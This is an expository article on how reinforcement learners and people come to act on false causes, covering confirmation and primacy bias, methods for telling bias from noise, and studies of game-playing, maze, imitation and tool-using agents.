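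### When confirmation bias pays

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz also found that this distortion can raise a learner's earnings. They simulated learners that saw the results of both options and chose between them with some randomness, according to

probability of choosing option 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₂)/β))

where V₁ and V₂ are the estimates and β sets the amount of noise. For comparison, they used a learner that kept a plain average of past rewards. Without noise, the plain average earned about 0.2% more. With β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the confirmatory learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more.

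Confirmation bias usually widens the gap between a learner's estimates of its options. In one example, the options gave a reward 65% and 35% of the time, and a moderately biased learner came to value the better one at about 0.8. By symmetry, it would value the other at about 0.2. With β = 0.1, a learner with accurate estimates would choose the better option 95% of the time, and one with the exaggerated estimates would choose it more than 99% of the time. A more severe bias lowered average earnings because too many learners settled on the worse option.

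The bias is harder to justify in a program than in a person. In the formula, doubling the gap has the same effect as halving β, so a programmer who can reduce the noise gets the benefit without false estimates, but a brain may not have that control. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found that most of the people in Palminteri's experiment had rates close to the best ones for their own level of noise, which suggests that the bias does them little harm.

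When Palminteri and colleagues reversed the payoffs of some pairs halfway through, participants with a stronger confirmation bias were slower to switch to the better option. The simulated learners still gained from the bias when payoffs reversed, but their earnings included the stable periods before and after the reversal. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* also predicts a smaller advantage in changing environments. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* argues that the bias can help groups too, again only when it is moderate.

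Of these errors, confirmatory updating most resembles its human namesake, because psychologists describe the people and the programs with the same equation. But the equation covers only part of what "confirmation bias" usually means. People also seek out evidence that agrees with them, whereas these participants saw both results whatever they preferred.

### Early experience in a neural network

With the simple update, old rewards soon have little effect on the estimate, but a neural network trained with a similar rule can still be influenced by its earliest experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) call this primacy bias.

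Some agents store their experience and train on random samples of it, which can bias them toward early experience because they reuse it more often. If an agent keeps everything and draws k samples at every step, then by step T it will have used the experience from step i about k × ln(T/i) times. With 32 samples per step, an experience from step 1,000 will have been used about 147 times by step 100,000, but one from step 50,000 only about 22 times. The network also has little else to fit when the early samples arrive, so it may learn their accidental details. What it learns then affects its actions, and therefore what it experiences next.

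The remedy is to periodically reset part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience, so that the agent relearns from a fuller record. Nikishin and colleagues report that resets improved performance on a wide range of tasks, including games played from raw images and control of simulated bodies. Two standard protections against overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network, did not necessarily help. On one running task with no sign of primacy bias, the resets caused drops in performance, but the agent recovered within a few thousand steps.

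These results support the idea that early experience was to blame, but they don't prove it, because a reset also removes any other fault that has developed in the network, including a general loss of its ability to learn. The similarity to people is in behaviour rather than mechanism. Early experience strongly influences both, but people usually form first impressions without rehearsing the same few events more than a hundred times, and they can't erase an impression while keeping the memories.

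### Plans that no available policy can carry out

In 2018 Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier described an error they called delusional bias. It arises because Q-learning picks the best next action separately in each situation, but a network of limited size may be unable to combine those choices in one policy.

Suppose a program's estimates share a parameter, so that if it prefers the red button in one room it must prefer red in the other too. In the first room, blue pays 3 and ends the game, while red opens the second room. There, blue pays 10 and red pays nothing. With no discounting, the two ways of valuing red in the first room are:

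- Q-learning takes the best action in the second room, which is blue, and gets 10.
- A consistent calculation keeps to policies the program can follow. A program that presses red in the first room will press red again, so the value is 0.

The best available policy is to press blue and take 3. But the target of 10 pushes the program towards red in both rooms, and once it prefers red, there is no longer any reason to go to the second room.

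*ConQUR* (2020) retells an example from Lu and colleagues in which Q-learning combines choices that no single policy available to the learner could make together. The best policy the learner can represent is worth 0.5, but Q-learning with some random exploration settles on a compromise worth 0.3. Better data would not help, because the error comes from combining those choices. *ConQUR* proposes penalising updates that no single policy could justify, and keeping several candidate networks so that the learner doesn't commit too early to one set of choices. A network flexible enough to represent every combination of choices would not have the problem.

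This error resembles human delusion only in name. A deluded person holds a false belief despite the evidence, but this program may estimate each reward correctly and still add up rewards from choices it cannot make together. Its mistake is closer to that of someone who buys a year's gym membership assuming he will go every morning, although he could in principle carry out his plan and the program could not.

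## How can an experiment tell a bias from noise?

Suppose 40 agents learn under noncontingent reward, each with four actions to choose from. Every agent ends up with a favourite that it chooses 97% of the time, and it chooses each of the others 1% of the time. Ten agents favour each action. An experimenter who pools their records will find that the rate for every action is

0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.25

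which is also what 40 agents choosing at random would produce. Every agent has a strong habit, but the average shows none. Research on superstition is especially open to this problem, because accidental reward should give different learners different habits.

The same thing can happen with people. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, had 40 people choose between pairs of shapes to earn points. In one pair, shape C earned a point a few trials later and shape D earned nothing. Participants chose C 49.5% of the time overall, as if nobody had a preference, but eight significantly preferred C and nine significantly preferred D. The delayed points arrived during trials with another pair, E and F, whichever shape the participant chose, but 26 of the 40 still significantly preferred one over the other.

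A 5% significance test should flag only about two people in 40 by chance, but it assumes that each choice is independent, and people often repeat a choice several times in a row. Someone who tossed a coin once every ten trials and stuck with the result until the next toss would show a "significant" preference in more than half of sessions this long. Many of the 26 preferences may therefore have been only long streaks.

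### Does the preference last?

An experimenter can separate lasting preferences from luck by finding each learner's favourite in the first half of its record and counting how often the learner chooses it in the second half. The 40 agents in the example chose their favourites 97% of the time, compared with 25% for agents that choose at random.

To tell a bias from noise, an experiment must use one set of trials to identify a person's preferred option and another to measure how often they choose it. Someone who chooses at random between two equal options ten times will usually choose one more often, and the more-chosen option's share will average 62%. Palminteri and colleagues measured the share of choices that went to the more-chosen symbol in pairs of equally good symbols. This share can't fall below 50%, but they used it to compare people with stronger and weaker learning biases, which is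 safer than comparing it with 50%.

In an experiment in *Choice-induced inter-trial inhibition is modulated by idiosyncratic choice-consistency*, 28 of 32 people preferred the same target in two separate blocks, although both targets gave the same reward. If chance had determined preferences separately in each block, about 16 people would have preferred the same target twice, and the probability of 28 or more doing so would be about one in 100,000.

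Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, offer a more general test. They split each person's trials at random into two halves, check whether an effect has the same direction in both, and repeat this 500 times. They compare how often the halves agree with how often they agree after the condition labels are shuffled. In a simulation, all 15 people responded to a manipulation, but some became faster and others slower. An ordinary test of the average found no significant effect (p = 0.30), while the two halves agreed 92% of the time. Of 136 effects in real data from other areas of psychology that were not significant on average, 85 were consistent within individuals.

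When choices come in streaks, comparing blocks that are far apart in time is safer than comparing random halves, because each half will contain part of every streak.

A lasting preference isn't necessarily a superstition. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* reports that 25 mice had very similar choice biases in tests 146 days apart. An animal may find one side easier to reach, so the experimenter still has to show that reward created the preference.

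### One agent or many?

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. Agents from the same algorithm can differ because they start with different random values and then have different experiences. Engineers control this randomness with a number called a seed, and each new seed produces a new individual. Many trials with one agent can show that it has a habit, but showing that the algorithm tends to produce habits takes many seeds.

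*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an effect called behavioural dependence in policies trained under two reward rules, with three seeds for each. Under one rule, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and it was statistically significant within every run. But the average is about 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the three runs give no good evidence that the rule itself raises or lowers the effect.

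More seeds help only if the experimenter reports how much the agents differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and another common algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. The scores were often skewed or had two peaks. On one pendulum task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the average didn't include those failures.

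The standard error is even less suitable, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 4,000 agents divided among four favourites as before, the standard error for any action's rate would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a graph would show every action at 25% with tiny error bars. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which here would run from 1% to 97%.

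*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates variation over time within a training run, between runs, and between repeated trials of a finished policy. An accidental habit should differ greatly between runs but very little between trials of one finished policy. If nearly all runs end with the same favourite action, something the runs have in common must favour it.

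### Designs that isolate the cause

Each of the following designs rules out a different explanation for a habit.

| Design | What the experimenter does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent against noncontingent reward | Rewards some learners for one action and others whatever they do | The learner cannot detect a real contingency |
| Yoked pairs | Gives one learner a reward whenever its partner earns one | The amount or timing of reward explains the difference |
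| Removal of the contingency | Trains an action with earned reward, then makes reward free | Free reward is enough to maintain the action, if the action fades |
| Presenting and withholding a cue | Shows a suspected cue on randomly chosen trials | The learner would have behaved the same way without the cue |
| Intervening on the ritual | Blocks the action or forces it | The action really does help |
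| Comparison with an ideal learner | Gives the same record to a learner that follows Bayes' rule | Misleading evidence justified the preference |

In a 1962 experiment by Appel and Hiss, pigeons pecked steadily during periods when food depended on pecking, and pecked less and less when it did not. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, caution that pecking rates can differ for other reasons, such as when the food arrives. Yoking two learners, so that both receive the same rewards at the same moments, removes this difference in timing.

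Yoking can also mislead, because the first animal earns food only while it is active, but its partner may be resting when the food comes. The same food could then affect them differently even if neither learns what causes it. Programs allow a closer match, because the experimenter can start both learners from identical copies. The copies must use different random numbers to choose their actions. Otherwise, the partner would start by making the same choices as the first learner, and its rewards would depend on those choices.

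An experiment that removes the link between a program's actions and its reward is informative only if the program is still learning. A program with learning switched off will keep following its old policy whatever happens to the reward.

In a test that uses a cue, the experimenter must present the cue at random. If it appears mostly near the end of a game, the learner may be responding to the stage of the game rather than to the cue. With random presentation, the experimenter can subtract the rate of the behaviour without the cue from the rate with it, the same subtraction used to calculate ΔP for outcomes. The same test works for agents that use software tools.

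Blocking a ritual can mislead the experimenter if the ritual has a side effect. Suppose a game character does a three-second spin in front of a door that takes three seconds to unlock. If the experimenter blocks the spin, the character tries the door too early and fails, which makes it look as if spinning opens the door. Replacing the spin with a three-second pause would show that only the delay matters.

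Comparing a learner with an ideal one shows how much of a false preference the evidence supports. Suppose a learner tries each button on the coin-toss machine four times, and left is rewarded three times and right once. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every reward rate equally likely would estimate 4/6 for left and 2/6 for right. If the learner's own estimates differ by 0.33, bad luck explains the whole gap, but if they differ by 0.7, the learner also has a fault. In Hirata and colleagues' experiment, only four of the 26 people who preferred E or F had received significantly more points just after choosing their favourite, and seven had received more after choosing the other shape. The points over the whole session therefore don't explain most of these preferences, although an early coincidence may have started some of them.

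### Could the pigeon tell what it had caused?

A learner may act as if it caused a reward because it can't tell whether it did, or because it has some reason to act that way even when it can tell. In 1978, the psychologist Peter Killeen devised an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities.

His pigeons pecked a lit key, which sometimes went off because of a peck and sometimes by itself. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right-hand key meant "I did it", pecking the left-hand key meant "I didn't do it", and correct answers earned food. The pigeons were correct on 80–90% of trials. They favoured whichever answer earned more food, and they were more likely to answer "I did it" when the key had gone off soon after a peck.

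Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and calculated two scores for each bird:

- sensitivity = ½ log₁₀ of (correct/wrong answers when the bird did it) × (correct/wrong answers when it didn't)
- bias = ½ log₁₀ of ("did it"/"didn't" answers when the bird did it) × ("did it"/"didn't" answers when it didn't)

These scores for two imaginary birds show why both are necessary.

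| | Bird A | Bird B |
|---|---|---|
| "I did it" on 40 trials where it did | 30 | 36 |
| "I did it" on 40 trials where it didn't | 10 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Bias towards "I did it" | 0 | 0.48 |

Bird B makes twice as many false claims, but it is just as good as bird A at telling the two kinds of trial apart.

The real birds in Gomes-Ng and colleagues' experiment could tell quite well whether they had switched off the key. They did worse when the event was a three-second blackout, and were close to chance when it was three seconds of access to food. Skinner's pigeons also received food, so this result weakens Killeen's conclusion that superstition is not a failure to detect causes. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that food disrupts the bird's memory of what it did, or that turning away to eat makes it lose track of which side key it was about to peck.

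They still agree with Killeen, because the birds showed no general tendency to answer "I did it". All six favoured the right-hand key, which meant "I did it" for three of them and "I didn't do it" for the other three. If it had meant "I did it" for every bird, a preference for one side would have looked like superstition. Both answers earned about the same amount of food, so the birds had little reason to favour either one. It remains possible that pigeons often can't tell whether they caused a feeding, and that other influences then determine how they act.

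### Random errors with a consistent direction

A learner can make a consistent error even if its rule is sound. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate how often an event happens by counting remembered cases, but misread each case with probability d. If the true frequency is p, the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose there is a 10% chance (d = 0.1) of mistaking an event for its absence, or the reverse. On average, a true frequency of 10% is then estimated as 18%, and 90% as 82%. The misreadings are random, but when an event is rare, many more absences are mistaken for events than events for absences. Averaging over more people doesn't remove this error, so it counts as bias even though noise produces it.

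Costello and Watts tested their explanation by combining four estimates so that the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise adds d to each of the four averages, and two of these are added and two subtracted, so the d terms cancel. The remaining terms are all multiplied by (1 − 2d), so they still sum to zero. In two experiments, people's individual estimates showed the usual biases, but this combination averaged very close to zero. If people used an unrelated rule of thumb for each estimate, there would be no reason for the errors to cancel.

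Costello and Watts apply their model only to simple probabilities, but the same arithmetic suggests how noise could create a causal illusion. Suppose 75% of patients recover with or without a drug. If someone misreads 5% of the treated cases and 20% of the untreated ones, their estimates of the recovery rates will average 72.5% and 65%. The drug then seems to help, even though the misreadings are random. If the two error rates were equal, the drug would seem to make no difference on average.

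### A correct answer at the end of the scale

The correct rating in the headache-drug experiment was 0 out of 100, so errors could only raise the average. If 20% of participants answered at random and everyone else was exactly right, the average would be 10.

Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) measured how much the rating scale matters in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. Participants watched a light and a series of electric shocks to a fictional character, and ΔP was zero. About half of them rated how strongly the light caused shocks on a scale from 0 to 100. The others used a scale from −100 (the light definitely prevented shocks) to 100, so the correct answer, 0, was in the middle.

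| | Average on 0 to 100 | Average on −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Light and shock each on 75% of trials | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Light and shock each on 50% of trials | 43.0 | 17.0 |
| Purely random answers | 50 | 0 |

The two-sided scale reduced the illusion but did not remove it. Even 17 was clearly above zero, with 118 people in that group. A one-sided scale can also understate how well a remedy works. Making the light and shocks less frequent lowered the average by about 14 points on the one-sided scale and 22 on the two-sided scale. Researchers who ask language models for such ratings face the same problem.

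Participants also estimated how many shocks would occur in 100 observations with the light on and 100 with it off. When the true rate was 75% either way, their estimates averaged about 72 with the light on and 45 with it off. Random misreading of the kind Costello and Watts describe can't fully explain the 45, because it can pull an estimate towards 50% but not past it. When the light was on for half the trials, the estimates were about 53 and 47, yet participants still tended to say that the light caused shocks. So part of the illusion seems to arise when people turn fairly accurate frequencies into a judgement about causes.

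### Repetition that looks like confirmation bias

Researchers usually can't observe a person's value estimates, so they infer them by fitting a model to the person's choices. If the model leaves out perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome, the fit can show a confirmation bias the person doesn't have, as Kentaro Katahira warned in 2018.

Suppose a learner values two options at 0.5 each and learns from wins and losses at the same rate, 0.3. A win raises its estimate for the chosen option to 0.65 and a loss lowers it to 0.35. The learner also tends to repeat its last choice, as if that option were worth 0.1 more. It therefore chooses as if its estimate were 0.75 after a win and 0.45 after a loss. An analyst who ignores repetition would attribute the rise of 0.25 to a learning rate of 0.5 for wins, and the fall of 0.05 to a rate of 0.1 for losses. The analyst would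 wrongly conclude that the learner learns five times as fast from wins as from losses.

This may have happened with real data. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalyses choice data from Palminteri and colleagues. When participants saw only the result of their own choice, a model without perseveration gave significantly higher learning rates for good news than for bad (p = 0.03). The difference disappeared (p = 0.88) once the model included a tendency to repeat that built up gradually over past choices. With a simpler form of perseveration, the difference was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.19). A gradual perseveration model also fitted best when participants saw the results of both options. Palminteri and colleagues had found that their confirmation model fitted better than a perseveration model, but the result of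 that comparison depends on the version of perseveration it includes.

More recent work therefore tests several explanations at once. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* compares a model with unequal learning rates, one with perseveration and one with both. The models in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* allow for a fixed preference for certain actions and a tendency to repeat actions, and some of them also allow a higher learning rate for either good or bad news.

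A model that includes both confirmation bias and a tendency to repeat choices may still be unable to separate them, particularly when there are few choices to fit. Researchers can check this with a recovery test. They simulate learners whose rules they know, using as many trials as the real experiment, and fit every candidate model to the simulated choices. If the analysis often finds a confirmation bias in simulated learners that only repeat their choices, the same finding in real people is weak evidence of that bias. Researchers should also check that the fitted learning rates are close to those used in the simulation.

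A resemblance between simulated and real behaviour is much weaker evidence. Hirata and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms on their task, and the simulated choices largely overlapped with their participants' choices. They do not claim that people used either algorithm, and they chose the algorithms' settings arbitrarily.

### A protocol for one agent

When the learner is a program, an experimenter can read and change its value estimates directly. Suppose an agent has pressed buttons 200 times on a four-button machine, where a coin toss decides every reward. It started with estimates of zero, uses α = 0.1, and chooses at random in 4% of rounds. It pressed button three 194 times and each of the others twice. The following checks would show whether it has a superstitious habit and what sustains it.

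1. **Test the preference.** Switch off learning and record 400 more presses. Find the favourite in the first 200 and count it in the second 200. Random pressing would give about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count near 194 leaves no doubt. With learning off, each press is a separate draw from the same policy, so streaks can't mislead the test.

2. **Test the machine.** Press every button 20,000 times in simulation. The standard error of the difference between two reward rates is then half a percentage point, small enough to reveal a real advantage of two points.

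3. **Compare the estimates with the evidence.** Suppose button three paid on 97 of its 194 presses and every other button paid once in two. The Bayesian described earlier would estimate 98/196 and 2/4, which are both 0.5. The agent's estimate for button three will be around 0.5, but its estimates for the others will be about 0.1, because they started at zero and have had only two updates. The gap of about 0.4 comes from the starting values and the learning rule, since the evidence supports no gap at all.

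4. **Make the estimates equal.** Set all four to 0.5 with learning still off and ties broken at random. If the false estimates sustain the habit, each button will now get about a quarter of the presses. If the agent keeps pressing button three, it has some other tendency, such as perseveration.

5. **Check that the agent can learn a real difference.** Restore the original estimates, switch learning back on and make button one pay 90% of the time. Its estimate needs about seven tries to overtake that of button three, and the agent tries it only about once in 100 presses. The check should therefore run for well over 700 presses. After only 200, the agent would probably seem unable to learn.

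6. **Train new agents.** Train 40 with free reward and 40 with no reward, each with a new seed. If the rewarded agents divide roughly evenly among the four buttons and the unrewarded ones have no favourites, accidental reward is the likely cause. If nearly all the rewarded agents favour button one, the experimenter should check how the program breaks ties. Many programs take the first action on the list, so they would press button one until it paid and then keep pressing it. The unrewarded agents would reveal this, because they would favour button one too.

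## Have trained game-playing and tool-using agents acted on false causes?

Agents that play video games or search the web are harder to check fully than an agent that presses four buttons, and researchers have sometimes called the agents' behaviour superstitious after only watching it. To show that an agent acts on a false cause, researchers have to change that cause, leave the real causes alone and see whether the behaviour changes.

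### The walk to the corner

In *Superstition in the Network*, Philip Bontrager and colleagues trained agents to play Invest, a game in which the player collects a few coins for points and can then walk onto any of three bankers. That banker immediately takes some of the points, disappears, and later returns with more points than it took.

| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in ticks | Profit | Profit if later points lose 1% of their value per tick |
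|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | −0.95 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. Five agents learned the game with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. All five learned the same routine. They collected the coins, paid the Green banker, ran to a corner on the far right of the map and waited there. When the banker returned, they paid him again and went back to the corner.

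This routine earned 69.6 points on average, more than five of the six planning programs that Bontrager and colleagues also tried. Those programs can simulate the result of a move before making it. The best scored 190.12, and the other five scored between 1 and about 18. The agents would have done better by standing next to the banker. If the walk took about 30 ticks each way, each investment took up about 60 ticks instead of 30.

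The agents also ignored the Red and Blue bankers. Ignoring Blue may have been reasonable, because many programs discount later reward by about 1% per step, and at that rate Blue's payment is worth less than the agent pays to get it. Discounting can't explain why they ignored Red. Early in training, the agents wandered onto all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss, and gave up Blue first, then Red, then Green. They later rediscovered only Green's payment. An agent that never pays Red stops seeing Red's payments, so this looks like the hot stove effect.

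Bontrager and colleagues explain the walk as the kind of superstition Skinner described. They assume that an agent wandered off after paying Green, happened to be at a certain spot when the money arrived, and kept going back there. When they repeated the training, the agent again ran to a particular spot, but a different one, as one would expect if the location were due to chance.

However, they also noticed that the time the agent took to reach the corner correlated with the arrival of the payment. They suggest that the agent used the walk to predict when the payment would arrive. If so, the agent need not have treated the corner as a cause of the payment.

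A timer could help this kind of agent learn. With the settings used, each update looks only five steps ahead and relies on value estimates for everything later, so credit for an investment has to pass back through about six such stretches. If the agent stands still, the screen may look much the same throughout the wait, and a network without memory then has to give nearly the same estimate to the first and last ticks. If the agent walks, every step looks different, and the estimates can rise steadily as the payment approaches.

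In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues showed that agents can use movement in this way. Their agents saw two flashes on a screen, up to 1.7 seconds apart, and then had to wait the same length of time before looking at a target. An agent with memory kept its gaze nearly still between the flashes. An agent without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path after the first flash, switched to another path at the second, and reached the target at about the right time. Deverett and colleagues mention rats that timed an interval with similarly fixed movements. These agents and rats had to act at the right moment to earn their reward, whereas the Green banker pays wherever the player is standing.

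To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could train new agents with a countdown to the payment on the screen. If the walk is only a timer, these agents won't need it and can wait next to the banker. If accidental reward creates the habit, it should still appear, because the payment will still arrive while the agent happens to be standing somewhere. The experimenter could also change the delay. A walk used as a timer should then get longer or shorter to match, although an agent that wanders at random will also get further from the banker during a longer delay. Blocking the corner wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would disrupt an agent that reads the time from its position just as much as one that treats the corner as the cause.

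Bontrager and colleagues reported neither test and relied on scores and videos. All five agents chose a corner on the far right, which favours the timer explanation, because accident alone should have scattered them more widely. Invest is therefore a suggestive early example, but it isn't good evidence that an agent acted on a false cause.

### A correlation that the agent creates

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how agents can learn false cues without any lucky coincidence, through what they call policy confounding. An agent that has settled on one way of doing a task sees only part of what could happen, and in that part, some otherwise unrelated things occur together.

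Their main example is a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a signal that is either green or purple. It then has to travel to the right and choose between a green goal and a purple one. The goal that matches the signal gives +1 and the other gives −1, and each step costs 0.1. The agent always sees where it is, but it sees the signal only at the start. It can remember its past observations. This is how the habit develops:

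1. At first the agent moves more or less at random. When it is in the upper part of the maze, the signal could have been either colour, so it can choose the right goal only by remembering the signal.
2. It learns to do this, and begins to reach the right goal.
3. It settles on the shortest routes. After a green signal it goes up at once, and after a purple signal it goes down.
4. From then on, it is in the upper part only when the signal was green. Its position now gives away the colour, so it can ignore the signal after the first move and still choose correctly.
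5. Further training contains no cases in which this fails, so nothing corrects it.

Suppose green and purple signals are equally common. While the agent moves at random, half of its visits to the upper route follow a green signal. If it goes up after 95% of green signals and 5% of purple ones, 95% of those visits follow green. If it always follows its routine, all of them do. The maze has not changed, so the agent's own choices have created the correlation.

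Suau and colleagues broke the correlation by putting a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. An agent that remembered the signal could still have reached the right goal, but agents trained with PPO often failed to. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their routes.

### The definition

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding with the do-operator, a notation from the study of causes. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the agent takes into account, such as its position. Writing do(Φ(s)) means that an experimenter sets that part by hand, and allows every situation that fits it, including those the agent would never reach by itself. Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some situation s and action a,

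R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R is the reward. It is also confounded if the two sides differ in what they predict about the next situation.

An agent with fixed routes always gets a reward of +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter places it there regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 or −1, and averages zero if the colours are equally common. The difference between +1 and this average is due to confounding.

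Suau and colleagues also prove a condition under which this happens. Suppose the task in general requires the agent to track certain facts, such as its position and the signal. If some policy lets the agent predict everything it encounters from only some of those facts, then that policy confounds the facts the agent keeps.

An agent may also rely on information the task doesn't require. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can work out where it is from the number of steps it has taken and ignore its surroundings. In Invest, the agent may have done the reverse and used its position to keep track of time. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and colleagues, who found signs that game-playing agents used the on-screen timer, or clouds in the background, to choose their actions.

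### Interventions on the maze agents

The ice changes the agent's position without changing the signal, so it is an intervention on the false cue. But the agents might fail on ice only because they had never learned to recover from a slip, so Suau and colleagues also intervened on the real cause, the signal. They gave the trained network the same sequence of observations twice, once with a green signal and once with a purple one, and measured how much its action probabilities changed.

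After 10,000 steps of training, the signal had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, where the agent chooses its goal. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and mattered only at the start. The agents had learned to use the real cause where they needed it, then stopped using it there. This is much stronger evidence than the videos of Invest.

The same failure appeared in two other mazes. In Key2Door, the agent starts near a key, picks it up and carries it along a corridor to a door. When Suau and colleagues started it near the door without the key, it did not reliably go to fetch the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, so it has nothing to remember. Its usual route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in and goes wrong when a diversion sends it to the bottom row.

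DQN did well in all three mazes, even with the changes. It trains on stored past experience, and a store of 100,000 steps still included its early wandering, when position and signal were unrelated. With a store of 10,000 steps, DQN also began to fail in the Frozen T-Maze. Adding randomness helped in that maze. PPO could still cope with the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its own, and so could DQN with the small store when it kept exploring 10% of the time. Randomness did not solve the problem in Key2Door.

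All the agents are likely to lose track of the signal once they settle on separate routes, so these errors don't cancel out across agents as accidental habits under noncontingent reward do. More experience of the same kind makes the error worse, because the agent meets even fewer exceptions.

Suau and colleagues designed the mazes to expose the problem, and they say their experiments don't show how common it is in realistic tasks.

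### More weight for rare cases

Subtracting a baseline reduces accidental habits under free reward, and it may also reduce policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares agents that learn from an action's raw value with agents that learn from its advantage, which is the action's value minus a baseline, the average value of the situation.

Suppose the agent judges situations by Φ alone. Suau proves that the advantage is then

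A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − average value of the alternatives)

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this exact situation and action occur among all those that look the same to the agent. If a combination makes up 99% of cases, the first factor is only 0.01, so it produces small updates. A rare combination keeps nearly its full weight.

Suau works this out for a Key2Door agent that considers only its position and is in the last cell before the door. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, however good the rest of the policy is. The advantages change as the agent improves:

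| How often the agent makes the best move | How often it has the key in this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from raw values gets a push of 1 towards moving right when it has the key and no push when it doesn't, so it gets no signal that the key matters. An agent that learns from advantages gets a strong push against moving right without the key, and almost no push towards the move it already makes correctly.

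In the experiments, agents trained with advantages did well in all three mazes and in the altered versions, while those trained with raw values did poorly in the altered versions. Yet PPO, which normally uses advantages, failed in the earlier study. Suau attributes this failure to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When nearly every advantage in a batch is as small as 0.006, rescaling makes them large again. In Key2Door, agents trained with this rescaling failed in the altered maze, and agents trained without it did well.

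Suau also switched the signal in the Frozen T-Maze. Agents trained with raw values ignored it after the start, but agents trained with advantages responded to it throughout the maze. The advantage-trained agents also kept using a variety of routes, whereas the others settled on one route for each colour. The weight of rare cases may therefore be only part of the explanation. An agent that varies its routes will often be in the upper part of the maze after a purple signal, and that alone means it has to remember the colour. Suau tested only the same three mazes and does not claim that advantages guarantee an agent will rely on true causes.

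### Copying an expert's actions

A program that learns by imitation trains on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. It can pick up a false cue even though it doesn't learn from reward and its own actions did nothing to create the cue.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a light on the dashboard that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in most moments of braking, so a program can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road, it then waits for the light before it brakes, and the light waits for the brake. A program that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians, and drives better.

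To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a number to the screen in the game Pong to show the player's previous action. With this number, programs predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played. They cite a similar result from simulated driving, where programs given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but had about twice as many collisions.

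They also used interventions to find the real causes. They trained a network that could play with any subset of its inputs hidden, tried different subsets in the game, and chose those that earned the most reward. In Pong, this method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as a widespread false cue, since an imitator that sees past observations can often work out what the expert just did and repeat it.

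### Tags that trigger a web search

The clearest evidence from a language model comes from *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers created the false cue themselves. They trained a model that could search the web or run Python code while answering a question. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where a search helps, and half were mathematical, where code may help. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

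In each training run, they added one tag to all the questions of one type. Three of the tags suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between markers, which is common in systems that answer from retrieved documents. None of them bore on whether a question needed a search. After training with one of these tags on the factual questions, Yang and colleagues gave the model maths questions with and without the tag. These are the percentages of searches:

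| Tag | Harder maths, with tag | Harder maths, without | School maths, with tag | School maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer format | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

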